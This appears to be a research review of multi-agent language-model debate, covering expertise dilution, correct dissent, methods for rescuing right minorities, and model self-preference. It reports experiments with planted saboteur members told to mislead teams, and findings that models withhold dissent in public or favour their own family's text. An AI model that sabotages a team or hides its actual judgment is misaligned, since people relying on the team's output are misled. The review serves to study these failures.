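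A 5.25-point gain for Qwen3 is arithmetically possible. If the two models' errors were independent, for example, only DeepSeek-R1 would be right on 12.4% of the questions, and only Qwen3 on 18.5%. If Qwen3 gave up a tenth of the right answers that only it had, it would lose about 1.9 points, so it would need to adopt 57% of the right answers that only DeepSeek-R1 had to gain 5.25 points overall. A stronger model can therefore learn from a weaker one if their errors differ enough and it can tell when to yield. Vamosi reports that Qwen3 defended its right answers better than DeepSeek-R1 did while still correcting many of its own errors.

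Extra attempts could also explain part of the gain, since the study had no same-model control. This effect can be large. In experiments by Nilayam and colleagues, three copies of GPT-4.1 corrected 26.6% of their errors in one exchange among themselves.

Only 148 of the 10,112 debates ended in disagreement, so the two models' final scores over the same questions could differ by at most 1.46 points. The reported scores, 89.41% and 87.45%, differ by 1.96, so they must cover different sets of questions, probably the debates that each model opened. If they do cover those debates, the 5.25-point gain is the improvement from Qwen3's opening answers to the pair's final answers, and it should be credited to the pair.

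Qwen3 was also more persuasive than DeepSeek-R1, and the way it argued may have contributed as much as its accuracy. Its median debate reply was 739 characters long, compared with 249 for DeepSeek-R1. More than a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's replies were at most 100 characters long, and some were just "yes" or "no", although its hidden reasoning was about as long as Qwen3's. When DeepSeek-R1 was right, it often gave Qwen3 little reason to change its answer. Vamosi read some of the debates that ended without agreement and judged that Qwen3's arguments would seem more correct to a non-expert even when they were wrong. That is an impression from a few transcripts, and Qwen3's arguments had not persuaded DeepSeek-R1 in those debates.

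Confidence did not help tell the two cases apart, because the models were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, partly because they were instructed to be confident. Both models were also more likely to change their answer when their opponent was more confident. Still, the debates corrected 577 wrong opening answers that the models had given with more than 90% confidence.

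Vamosi tested only this pair, and the result does not hold for every unequal pair. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) describes strong models that abandoned their own correct judgments to reach early agreement with weaker partners.

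## Expertise dilution: how weaker members pull a stronger one down

Expertise dilution is the opposite of capability transfer. One member states the right answer, but the group settles on a different one, so the team does worse than a single call to its best member would have.

Weaker members can pull down a stronger one because the team doesn't identify its expert, or because it identifies the expert but doesn't follow it. Reliably labeling the expert would help in the first case but do little in the second.

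### Identifying the expert and following it

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) looked for both failures in teams of four. Each member first answered alone, then talked with the others for four rounds and answered again. The speaking order changed at random because position alone can give a speaker influence. The team's answer was the majority of the final answers.

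Three of the tasks came from research on human groups. In two of them, the team ranks 15 items by usefulness after an accident. One is a crash landing on the Moon, with the correct order supplied by NASA, and the other is a yacht fire, with the correct order supplied by the US Coast Guard. In the third task, the team ranks four candidates for student president. The facts that all members share point to the wrong order, and the team can find the right one only by using the facts that not everyone has. The score is the ranking error, the total number of places the items are from their correct positions. The worst possible error is 112 for 15 items and 8 for four candidates.

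The members were copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini or both. Pappu and colleagues made one member the expert by giving it the official reasoning about the items or all the hidden facts, so its advantage lay in its prompt and not in its general ability. In some runs nobody told the team who the expert was. In others, a message named the expert, told the members to adopt its complete ranking as a baseline and warned them not to average. Two differences then separate the failures:

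identification gap = (team's error with the expert hidden) − (team's error with the expert named)

use gap = (team's error with the expert named) − (expert's error alone)

| Task | Expert alone | Team, expert hidden | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

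Naming the expert made no difference on the Moon task and almost none on the sea task, so nearly all of the loss on those tasks came from teams failing to use the expert's knowledge even when they knew who the expert was. On the student president task, naming the expert removed a little under half of the loss. When the expert wasn't named, teams on this task did worse than a random ordering, which has an average error of 5, because the shared facts misled them.

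When all four members had the expert's information, the team did about as well as one expert alone (last column), so four rounds of discussion among four models don't by themselves make answers worse. This control had fewer runs than the others, but the gaps to be explained are large.

Pappu and colleagues also tested a stronger instruction to defer on the Moon task by letting an automatic optimiser rewrite the message. In the final version, members were to treat the expert's ranking as correct by default, and copying it exactly was described as the safest strategy. The team's error fell from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone. This closed two thirds of the gap, but with a prompt that left almost nothing to discuss. These models could follow an expert, but they didn't do so under the milder instruction to adopt its ranking and change it only for good reason.

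### What the benchmark shortfall is measured against

Pappu and colleagues also report that teams fell short by 6.3% to 41.1% on five benchmarks, a range that is easy to misread. The comparison is not with the best single model. It is with a ceiling that credits the team whenever at least one member is right, like the perfect chooser in the earlier sections:

shortfall = (ceiling − team's accuracy with the expert hidden) ÷ ceiling

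On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, at least one team member was right on 47.5% of the questions, but the team was right on 28%. The team scored 19.5 points, or 41.1%, below what it would have scored by choosing a correct member's answer whenever there was one. The paper's conclusion attributes its whole range of losses to teams that knew who the expert was, but the 41.1% comes from teams that didn't.

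The members here were different models, such as GPT-5, o3-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku on MMLU-Pro. Each benchmark supplied 100 questions:

| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Best single model | Team, expert hidden | Team, expert named | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.0% | 86.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 73.0% | 78.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
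| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 44.0% | 52.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.0% | 29.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 61.0% | 73.5% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

When the expert's identity was hidden, four of the five teams finished within two points of their best member, a difference that means little on 100 questions. Dilution was clear only on MATH-500, where GPT-4o-mini scored 73.5% alone, its three teammates scored between 33.5% and 59.5%, and the team scored 63%. Part of that loss came from the discussion format, since the same models reached 70% in the format of Du and colleagues and 71% when members could abstain.

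A large capability gap did not always produce dilution. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 was right 29% of the time and its teammates at most 15%, yet the team did almost as well as GPT-5 alone. When the models voted without discussion, the weaker teammates could outvote GPT-5, and the score was 14 points lower, about half the team's score with discussion. The discussion must often have brought weaker members over to the right answer.

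When Pappu and colleagues named the expert, the teams beat their best single model on four of the five benchmarks, by 5 to 8 points on three of them and by 1.5 on MATH-500. A real team could not get this help, because the researchers chose a new expert for each question from the members that had answered it correctly. Naming the expert therefore gave the team information about the correct answer. One of the optimised prompts stated that the expert's first answer was known to be correct.

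These results also complicate the paper's claim that using expertise is the main difficulty. Telling the team which member was the expert closed 7.0 of the 12.8 points between the team and the ceiling on GPQA, 9.0 of 11.3 on SimpleQA and 12.0 of 16.0 on MATH-500, so most of the shortfall on those benchmarks came from not knowing whom to follow. It closed 8.0 of 19.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam and none of the gap on MMLU-Pro. The claim therefore fits two of the ranking tasks much better than it fits the benchmarks.

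Lucky guesses inflate the ceiling. If four members guess independently among four options, at least one will be right on about 68% of questions, but discussion could not reveal which one. Part of the gap between a team's score and the ceiling therefore reflects knowledge the team never had.

### Compromise and team size

To see why teams overruled a named expert, Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro label the turns in about 30 conversations from each ranking task. Two people checked 50 conversations and agreed with 94% of its labels. In one Moon discussion, a non-expert wanted to move the portable heating unit up to 7th place. The expert refused, explaining that the crew would be on the lit side of the Moon and that their spacesuits already controlled temperature. Another member called these points valid but proposed 8th place as a compromise. The expert's reasons were about whether the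 heater was useful at all, and they didn't support 8th place.

On the Moon and student president tasks, teams finished further behind their expert when non-experts proposed more compromises (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69) and when the expert conceded more (0.58 and 0.61). The gap was smaller when teammates deferred more to the expert (−0.44 and −0.68). On the sea task, none of these correlations was distinguishable from zero, and teams whose experts held their position tended to have slightly larger gaps, the reverse of the pattern elsewhere.

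The correlations cannot establish that compromise caused the losses, because a team that disagrees more has more chances to compromise and may also find the task harder. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable encourages compromise, but they did not compare trained models with versions without this training. The optimised prompt gives better evidence of a causal link, because it discouraged compromise and the error fell.

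Dilution also grew with team size when Pappu and colleagues ran the ranking tasks with two, four and eight members, always for four rounds. Larger teams were further from their expert in all three tasks, whether or not the researchers named the expert, with correlations from 0.32 to 0.59. But each team had only one expert, who made up half of a team of two and an eighth of a team of eight. The result therefore shows the effect of adding uninformed members, which doesn't establish that size itself is harmful. A test of size alone would compare one expert among four members with two among eight.

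### Weak votes and weak arguments

In Pappu's ranking tasks, the experts had better information than their teammates, while Wynn and colleagues (September 2025) studied teams whose members differed in ability. GPT-4o-mini was the strongest, followed by Llama-3.1-8B and then Mistral-7B. Three members answered each question, revised twice after reading one another's answers, and then voted. The researchers compared this result with a vote on the first answers. Each figure averages five runs of 100 questions. Alone, GPT-4o-mini scored 74.8% on CommonSenseQA (common-sense questions), 82.6% on MMLU and 93.2% on GSM8K.

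| Team | CommonSenseQA, before → after debate | MMLU, before → after debate | GSM8K, before → after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
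| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

On CommonSenseQA, debate lowered accuracy in every mixed team and in all three teams made up of copies of one model. It raised accuracy in two of the seven mixed teams on MMLU and in four on GSM8K. Several of these changes are smaller than the variation between runs. Only one mixed team scored higher than GPT-4o-mini alone on any task. It did so by 1.4 points on GSM8K, and two of its three members were GPT-4o-mini.

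On CommonSenseQA, a team of one GPT-4o-mini and two Mistral copies scored 15.4 points below GPT-4o-mini alone, and most of that gap existed before the debate began. Giving the two weaker members a vote accounts for 12.4 of those points, and the debate accounts for the other 3.0. On MMLU, the same team lost 16.8 points through the vote and another 7.0 through the debate. Weaker members could therefore lower a team's score without persuading anyone, and in this team their arguments lowered it further.

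The worst case was a team of one Llama and two Mistral copies on MMLU. Debate lowered its accuracy from 40.0% to 28.0%, below the 34.0% that Mistral scored alone, so the exchange itself did harm beyond what the weakest member's ability can explain. Mistral's instability contributed, since three Mistral copies lost 9.2 points on MMLU when they debated one another. A weak member did little extra harm to a team of stronger models. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini and one Mistral lost 2.2 points on CommonSenseQA, compared with 0.8 for three copies of GPT-4o-mini, a difference within the noise.

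Overall, members changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and they gave up a right answer most often when no teammate shared it. Stronger models were not consistently better at keeping right answers. On GSM8K, both the strongest and the weakest model kept theirs much more often than Llama did. To test whether a tendency to agree caused the harmful changes, Wynn and colleagues also promised members a payoff for each correct answer and told them to maximise it. This did not reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases they became more frequent.

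### A 25-point fall that talk does not explain

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) report a much larger fall in *The Cost of Consensus*. In their May 2026 experiments, ten team members answered each question, then revised twice after reading the other nine members' answers. On GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in grade-school math problems with larger, less common ones, a team of five Qwen2.5-7B and five Llama-3.1-8B copies scored 33.7%, 25.1 points below the 58.8% scored by a team of ten Qwen copies.

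The mixed team's score fell just as much without any debate, so the drop doesn't seem to come from Llama talking Qwen out of its right answers. When members only reconsidered their own answers, the mixed team scored 35.0% and the Qwen team 61.0%, a difference of 26.0 points. Mixing stronger and weaker answers can't fully explain the drop either, because the mixed team also finished below ten Llama copies, which scored 39.3% after debating.

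Before the first exchange, at least one of the ten members was right on only 19.3% of the questions in the mixed team, compared with 39.7% for ten Qwen copies and 45.3% for ten Llama copies. A team with five copies of each model should not score so far below both on this measure. The mixed team answered 100 questions in one run, while the Qwen team answered 1,017 questions three times, so an unlucky sample or a fault in the run may account for much of the fall. The 25-point figure is therefore poor evidence that weaker members persuade stronger ones.

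The opposite happened when Llama worked with Ministral-3-8B on the same task. That team scored 62.0% after debate, 22.7 points above the better of the two single-model teams. It scored 50.0% when its members reconsidered alone. This comparison is also weak because it comes from a single small run.

The results were more consistent on questions from difficult MMLU subjects, such as college physics and formal logic. After debate, the two mixed teams finished 12.4 and 14.0 points below the best single-model team. In the team of Qwen and Llama, at least one member was right on 74.7% of these questions at the start. That share fell to 65.0% after debate but rose to 81.3% when the members reconsidered alone. For ten Qwen copies, it fell only about one point after debate. Reading one another's answers therefore removed right answers that some members of the mixed team already had. The effect on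 the team's vote was smaller. The vote was right on 48.3% of questions after debate and 51.7% after the members reconsidered alone.

### Why one saboteur failed and another did harm

If compromise wastes an expert's knowledge, it might also blunt the influence of a member that is trying to mislead. Pappu and colleagues tested this on the Moon and sea tasks. They gave one member the worst possible ranking, told it to make the team do badly and gave the others no special information. The team's error barely rose, whatever the size of the team. Nilayam and colleagues, by contrast, found that a GPT-OSS peer defending wrong answers left its Qwen teammates less accurate than they were with no such peer. The two designs differ in nearly every respect that could matter:

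| | Pappu and colleagues | Nilayam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Rank 15 items | Give one answer to a problem |
| What the saboteur defends | The worst possible ranking | A plausible wrong answer |
| Capability gap | None by design | Saboteur's model stronger in the harmful cases above |
| Team | Two, four or eight members | Three members |
| Score | Error in the team's ranking | Accuracy of the honest members |
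| Repetition | Three runs per condition | Usually three runs of 262 or more problems |

When a team ranks items, it can compromise by averaging its members' answers, which dilutes an expert's judgment but also limits the harm a saboteur can do. Suppose three members place an item 6th and the fourth places it 2nd, so the average is 5th. If the fourth member is an expert and 2nd is correct, the team loses three quarters of what the expert could have contributed. If the fourth member is a saboteur and 6th is correct, the team avoids three quarters of the harm. A mathematics problem has no halfway answer, so a receiver that gives in to a wrong answer adopts it completely.

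Some saboteurs' claims were also easier to dismiss than others. The worst possible ranking puts the most useful items last, and even models without expert information know enough to find that odd. Nilayam's saboteur defended plausible wrong answers to problems that the receivers often couldn't solve. The saboteur's greater ability also mattered, since only saboteurs from stronger models did much harm in the first exchange.

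The capability gap can't be the whole explanation, though, because equally able saboteurs also did harm on single-answer tasks. In Nilayam's debates on MuSiQue, one copy of Gemma-3-12B defending wrong answers left the honest Gemma copies 9.5 points less accurate by the last round. A weaker Qwen-2.5-7B saboteur had no clear effect in the first exchange, but by the last round it had lowered the Gemma copies' accuracy by 4.5 points. A team that ignores a bad contribution at first may therefore still be swayed if it is repeated.

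*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* adds that the damage depends on the task even when the saboteur is a copy of its teammates. In teams of GPT-4.1, a GPT-4.1 saboteur raised the flip rate from 0.4% to 7.3% on SciBench, a set of science problems, but only from 8.7% to 9.1% on hard mathematics. In the mathematics debates, the saboteur drew some honest copies to its wrong answer but kept others from abandoning right answers, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

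The protective effect in the ranking tasks may also be smaller than it looks. In the main ranking experiments, averages over 30 runs had a standard error of about 1.5 places. An average over three runs would be roughly three times as uncertain, so a moderate loss could go unnoticed. Neither study varied the halfway answers, the implausible ranking and the lack of a capability gap one at a time, so it is unclear which did most to protect the teams. A direct test would have a stronger model defend a plausible but wrong ranking to the same teams.

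## Correct dissent: whether a weaker model that is right survives the discussion

A team that resists a saboteur may also resist a lone dissenter who is right. How much this hurts the team depends on the base rate of correct dissent, which is how often the weaker model is right when it disagrees with the stronger one. In the illustration with 100 questions, the models disagreed on 44, and the weaker one was right on 12 of those (27%).

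For questions on which exactly one model is right, the base rate follows from two numbers:

weaker model's share = ½ × (1 − capability gap ÷ share of questions where exactly one model is right)

In the illustration this share is ½ × (1 − 20 ÷ 44), or 27%. It would be 50% for two equally accurate models, and it falls as the gap widens. If the stronger model were right on 90 questions instead of 80, with errors still independent, the gap would be 30 points, exactly one model would be right on 42 questions, and the share would be 14%. Shared mistakes also lower it. If both models miss the same hard questions, so that the weaker one is right on only 4 that the stronger one misses, exactly one model is right on 28 questions and the share is 14%. More answer options lower the share too, because the models can then disagree when both are wrong. If two wrong models never gave the same answer, the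 8 questions that both miss would become disagreements, and the weaker model would be right on 12 of 52, or 23%.

Real pairs of models vary widely. Nilayam and colleagues counted how often only one of two models was right before any discussion, and the last column below follows from their counts:

| Stronger model | Weaker model | Task | Capability gap (points) | Only the stronger right | Only the weaker right | Weaker model's share |
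|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | GPT-4.1 | MATH | 3.5 | 10.2% | 7.2% | 41% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-2.5-7B | MuSiQue | 10.8 | 21.8% | 10.7% | 33% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-2.5-7B | MATH | 9.7 | 16.4% | 7.4% | 31% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 4.8 | 8.6% | 3.1% | 26% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen-2.5-72B | MATH | 14.7 | 16.4% | 1.9% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen-2.5-7B | MATH | 21.5 | 25.2% | 2.0% | 7% |
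| GPT-OSS-120B | Llama-3.1-70B | MATH | 36.0 | 38.1% | 2.0% | 5% |

The accuracy gap between two models is a poor guide on its own. Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are less than 5 points apart, but both solve most grade-school problems, so they rarely disagree, and even a small lead means the stronger model is right in most of their disagreements. By contrast, when Llama-3.1-70B contradicts GPT-OSS on a hard mathematics problem, Llama is right about one time in twenty, so a team loses little by ignoring it.

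A dissenter that is right can lose by dropping its answer, as minority judges in Carro's panels sometimes did, or by keeping it and failing to persuade anyone. Nilayam's weaker models dropped right answers at very different rates. GPT-4.1 dropped 24.3% of them when Gemini-2.5-Flash was wrong and 34.3% when GPT-OSS was wrong, while Llama-3.1-70B dropped none in about 30 such cases. Each team had two copies of the weaker model and one stronger model. A single weaker model would probably drop right answers more often, since Hao's GPT-4o copies followed whichever side had more members.

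### A stronger model that listened

Even if the weaker model keeps its correct answer, that answer prevails only if the stronger model adopts it. On the mathematics tasks, stronger models did so only 14.7% to 36.9% of the time. They also gave up only 5.7% to 7.5% of their own correct answers when the peer was wrong.

Models changed their answers far more often on MuSiQue. Two copies of Gemma-3-12B worked with one Qwen-2.5-7B, which was 10.8 points less accurate, on 300 open-answer questions. This gave 600 cases in which a Gemma copy read Qwen's answer. Only Qwen was right in 64 cases, and Gemma adopted the right answer in 40 of them (62.5%). Only Gemma was right in 131 cases, and it gave up its answer in 31 of them (23.7%). These changes gave Gemma a net gain of 9 right answers, or 1.5 points of accuracy.

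The results are similar in the comparison with three copies of Gemma. Qwen's presence raised the correction rate by 9.67 points and the corruption rate by 9.25. Accuracy rose by 1.17 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The gain formula also predicts almost no gain from a weaker peer.

Gemma was not simply credulous. It followed Qwen more than two and a half times as often when Qwen was right. But Qwen's wrong dissent was twice as common as its right dissent, and that used up most of the benefit. For any receiver, a weaker peer's dissent helps only if the base rate is above a break-even share:

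break-even share = (rate of giving up right answers to wrong dissent) ÷ (that rate + rate of adopting right dissent)

On MuSiQue, Gemma breaks even if Qwen is right in 27.5% of the cases where exactly one of the two is right. Qwen was right in 33% of them, so Gemma came out slightly ahead. A receiver that can't tell right dissent from wrong adopts both at the same rate, so it breaks even only if the weaker model is right in half of these cases. A weaker model is always right in fewer than half. If Gemma had followed Qwen 62.5% of the time whether or not Qwen was right, it would have gained 40 right answers and lost about 82, lowering its accuracy by 7 points. Such a receiver does better by ignoring the weaker model, even though it then loses every right answer that only the weaker model has.

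Gemma changed its answer to match Qwen's about four times as often on MuSiQue as on the mathematics problems, but it was no better at judging when Qwen was right. On the mathematics problems, Gemma adopted 14.7% of Qwen's right answers and gave up 5.8% of its own right answers. On MuSiQue, it adopted 62.5% and gave up 23.7%. The ratio is about 2.5 to 1 on both tasks, and Gemma gained little from changing its answers on either.

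The MuSiQue result comes from a single run with one pair of models. An answer also had to match a reference answer or one of its listed variants to count as correct, so some of the 31 corruptions could be only changes of wording. Qwen was more useful to a Gemma copy whose other teammate was defending wrong answers. In that team, replacing one honest Gemma with an honest Qwen made the remaining honest Gemma 5.0 points more accurate after the first exchange. By the last round, the effect had fallen to −3.0 points, indistinguishable from zero.

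### How often a vote buries a right minority

Most other research on dissent studies the model in the minority without establishing that it is the weaker one. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, June 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,754 questions from six benchmarks. Each model answered alone and then took part in two rounds of debate. After the debate, the models were still split two to one on 686 questions (39.1%), and the lone model was right on 175 of these (25.5%). That share ranged from 14.0% on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, to 47.0% on common-sense questions. A majority vote scored 74.3%, and always choosing correctly between the majority and the lone model would have scored 84.3%.

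These counts include only dissenters that held out to the end, because a model that was right at first and then gave way is no longer counted as a minority. He and colleagues also prompted each model to play a different role, such as a rigorous auditor or an intuitive challenger. They do not rank the three models by accuracy alone, so the lone dissenter may be the strongest or the weakest.

They attribute the loss of right answers to mistakes that models share because they learn from similar text. But unrelated errors could also produce a rate of one in four. If three models were each right 75% of the time on two-option questions, and their errors were independent, the lone model would be right in 25% of the two-to-one splits.

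The 25.5% may also make the majority look more accurate than it was. He and colleagues count the majority as right in the other 511 splits, although both sides can be wrong when a question has several options. By that count, the majority was right in 74.5% of the splits and in about 74% of all the other questions. Three models that agree should be more reliable than three that disagree, so neither side was probably right in some of the 511.

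To rescue right minorities, He and colleagues trained a classifier that decides when to overturn the vote. It consists of many small decision trees, fitted to debates whose right answers are known, and it works from 22 measurements of each debate:

- Ten describe how the models argued, such as whether the lone model kept its position throughout, whether it brought new arguments, and how often others endorsed each side's reasoning.
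- Four describe the votes, such as how many different answers there were at the start.
- Eight come from GPT-4o, which rates the reasoning on each side without seeing the right answer and counts the models that switched without giving a reason.

The classifier uses these to estimate the probability that the minority is right, and overturns the vote only if that probability exceeds a threshold. He and colleagues set the threshold separately for each benchmark, requiring that at least 95% of correct majority votes stand. The thresholds ranged from 0.60 on grade-school arithmetic to 0.94 on WinoGrande.

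The classifier overturned 48 majority votes, 39 of them correctly, and raised accuracy by 1.71 points. It recovered 22.3% of the correct minority answers. Arithmetic gained most, with 11 correct changes and no wrong ones, perhaps because it is easy to detect in a debate when a lone model points out a calculation error. On common-sense questions, where correct minorities were most frequent, the classifier made only 3 correct changes and 2 wrong ones. When GPT-4o read the same debates and ruled on them directly, it recovered 70 correct minority answers but wrongly overturned 94 majorities, so accuracy fell by 1.37 points.

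The 1.71-point gain is probably optimistic, because He and colleagues chose each threshold on the same predictions they then scored. They acknowledge that this risks overfitting, especially on a benchmark with only 33 splits. Using the best single threshold for all six benchmarks gained 1.08 points. The classifier still gained 1.43 points without GPT-4o's ratings, so it depends on them only slightly.

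### Auditing the reasoning where it divides

In February 2026, Yang, Li and colleagues, in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, tried comparing the models' reasoning. Their program cuts each model's written solution into steps and merges steps that mean nearly the same thing. The solutions then form a tree that branches wherever they differ. At each branching point, an auditor model reads the steps the solutions share and the next few steps on each branch. It picks the branch with the better arithmetic, logic and assumptions, then moves to the next branching point. If it keeps more than one branch open and they end in different answers, it makes a final comparison.

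In one pizza problem, for example, one branch mixed up quantities for pizzas of different sizes, and another counted a person named Kate whom the problem did not mention. The auditor rejected both and reached the right answer, which only a minority had given.

Auditors tend to favour the branch with more supporters. Yang and colleagues therefore trained theirs on pairs of branches, one leading to the right answer and one to a wrong answer, and balanced the pairs so that the number of supporters did not reveal which branch was right.

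They tested the auditor separately on questions where the majority was right and on questions where the majority was wrong but some member was right. The break-even share allows a comparison with He's classifier and with models that judge whole solutions. It is here the share of right minorities, among these two kinds of question, above which a method beats the plain vote:

| Method | Right minorities recovered | Right majorities lost | Break-even share |
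|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on debate records, six benchmarks | 22.3% | 1.8% | 7% |
| GPT-4o judging the same debates | 40.0% | 18.4% | 32% |
| Auditor, grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) | 65.4% | 2.7% | 4% |
| Model judging whole solutions, GSM8K | 6.7% | 10.4% | 61% |
| Auditor, competition mathematics (AMC) | 81.8% | 8.3% | 9% |
| Model judging whole solutions, AMC | 72.7% | 16.7% | 19% |

GPT-4o lost accuracy in He's debates because the minority was right in 25.5% of the splits, and GPT-4o needed 32% to break even. It recovered nearly twice as many right minorities as the classifier, but a method that loses few right majorities can miss most right minorities and still gain accuracy. Yang's auditor did well at both recovering right minorities and keeping right majorities. It beat majority voting by about 3.2 points on average across four benchmarks and four ways of organising a team.

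The tests used models of only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the gain was smaller for stronger models. In an ordinary debate on grade-school arithmetic, the auditor added 3.7 points for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.4 for Qwen2.5-7B, which already scored 93.6% by voting. Each team in the reported results consisted of copies of one model, so the minority was a copy that had reasoned differently, not a weaker model. The method might still suit a weaker dissenter, because the auditor judges a few steps at a time and does not need to know which model wrote them. It cannot help when no model has the right answer, or when the solutions are so similar that the tree has no branches.

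### A correct reading that the summary dropped

The right answer can also disappear when one model summarises what the others wrote. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied six systems in which AI agents play doctors, discuss a case and agree on an answer, in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*. They ran 14,400 cases from sets of medical questions, half of them with images, and had Gemini 3 Flash check the record at fixed steps for ten kinds of failure.

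In one radiology case, an agent correctly recognised that the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces of the brain, were enlarged, but two others read them as normal. The summarising model had the correct reading in the record but still chose the majority's answer.

The audit found such a loss in 5.11% of all cases, including the many in which no minority was right, so this figure is not comparable with He's 25.5%. The rate was below 4% at the first summary and decision, and between 17% and 19% in the second and third rounds. Several of the systems continue only when the agents have not agreed, so cases in the later rounds more often contain a dissenting view that can be lost.

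The figure also depends on the checking model. Zhu and colleagues had medical experts review 200 of the failures that model had flagged, 20 of each kind, and the experts rejected 48. If the same proportion holds for lost minorities, the true rate is nearer 4%. One model filled every role in each run, so the dissenting agent differed from its colleagues in its assigned specialty and in what it happened to write, but not in ability.

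### Dissent that nobody states

A team also can't learn from a disagreement that a member keeps to itself. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, measured how often this happens, in experiments from August and September 2026. The members of each team were copies of one model that held different information. Five copies formed a hiring panel and had to choose the candidate with more positive findings. The shared briefing listed three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. An informed member's private notes added one for the weaker candidate and four for the stronger, so it counted five to four for the stronger. The other members' notes added one for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger, so they counted four to three for the weaker. In most teams, therefore, only a minority started with the right answer,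 and those members had better information than the rest, unlike a weaker model in a mixed team.

In each of three rounds, every copy stated an answer to the group and could disclose one private finding. A separate query asked for its answer in private. Mansuri and colleagues used the two answers to estimate three rates:

- The withholding rate is how often a copy states the majority's answer when its previous private answer was different.
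- The internalisation rate is how often such a copy also gives the majority's answer in private.
- The net correction rate is how often copies that see dissent change from wrong to right, minus how often they change from right to wrong.

They then derived the withholding rate above which a small right minority dies out:

critical withholding rate = net correction ÷ (net correction + internalisation)

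If almost everyone on a team is wrong, the correct minority gains members each round in proportion to the dissent it states, (1 − withholding) × net correction, and loses members in proportion to withholding × internalisation. The minority grows only if the first product is larger. With illustrative rates of 0.6 for net correction and 0.5 for internalisation, it grows as long as its members withhold their dissent less than about 55% of the time.

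Across nine models, the further a team's withholding rate rose above its critical rate, the less discussion improved on the first vote. Withholding fell when models were told to answer honestly and rose when they were told to value team cohesion. The pattern held on two further benchmarks but was unclear on MuSiQue, where the net correction rate was always negative and the formula predicted no recovery. Teams still gained a little there, mostly because disclosed documents stayed visible and wrong answers were scattered. The formula does not account for teams that recover because a member discloses a decisive fact.

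Some copies counted as withholding their answer had actually been persuaded. To test whether withholding causes the loss, Mansuri and colleagues controlled it directly for four models. When the program replaced every public answer with the visible majority's, discussion produced almost no gain. When it published every private answer instead, only GPT-4o-mini gained, because the other three models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, already gave the same answer in public and in private.

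Models that reason before answering withheld less, but discussion still helped them less. They more often adopted the majority's answer in private as well, and they tended to share findings that supported their own choice and withhold those that pointed to the right answer. All six models tested gained more from discussion with reasoning switched off (or, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, reduced to the lowest setting). GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, shared more of the decisive findings than the reasoning models did and gained more from discussion.

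## Same-family favouritism and self-recognition

Which model wrote a dissenting answer may also affect whether a team adopts it. If models favour text from their own family, a model could gain more influence than its accuracy justifies when the team includes other models from the same family. A judge could likewise favour a debater from its own family.

Suppose Qwen2.5-7B accepts a wrong answer from the larger Qwen2.5-72B. The larger model's writing may resemble its own, or the two may have learned the same mistake from similar training data. Researchers often run four different things together here, and each needs its own experiment:

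| | Meaning | Experiment that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | A model rates its own text higher than the text deserves | Keep the text fixed and compare the author's rating with other models' ratings |
| Self-recognition | A model can tell its own text from others' | Show it unlabelled texts on one subject and ask which it wrote |
| Family preference | A model overrates text by another member of its family | Keep the text fixed and compare a relative's rating with ratings from other families, leaving the author out |
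| Shared mistakes | Related models give the same wrong answers | Give models questions with known answers, and compare how often related and unrelated pairs of equal accuracy make the same error |

Shared mistakes can look like favouritism. A judge that treats 91 as prime will approve any essay that contains the same error, whoever wrote it. The judge itself and related models are more likely to write such essays, so the judge will seem to favour its family. To rule this out, a researcher can have an unrelated model restate the same answer in its own words and see whether the judge's rating drops.

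### The 2024 study of news summaries

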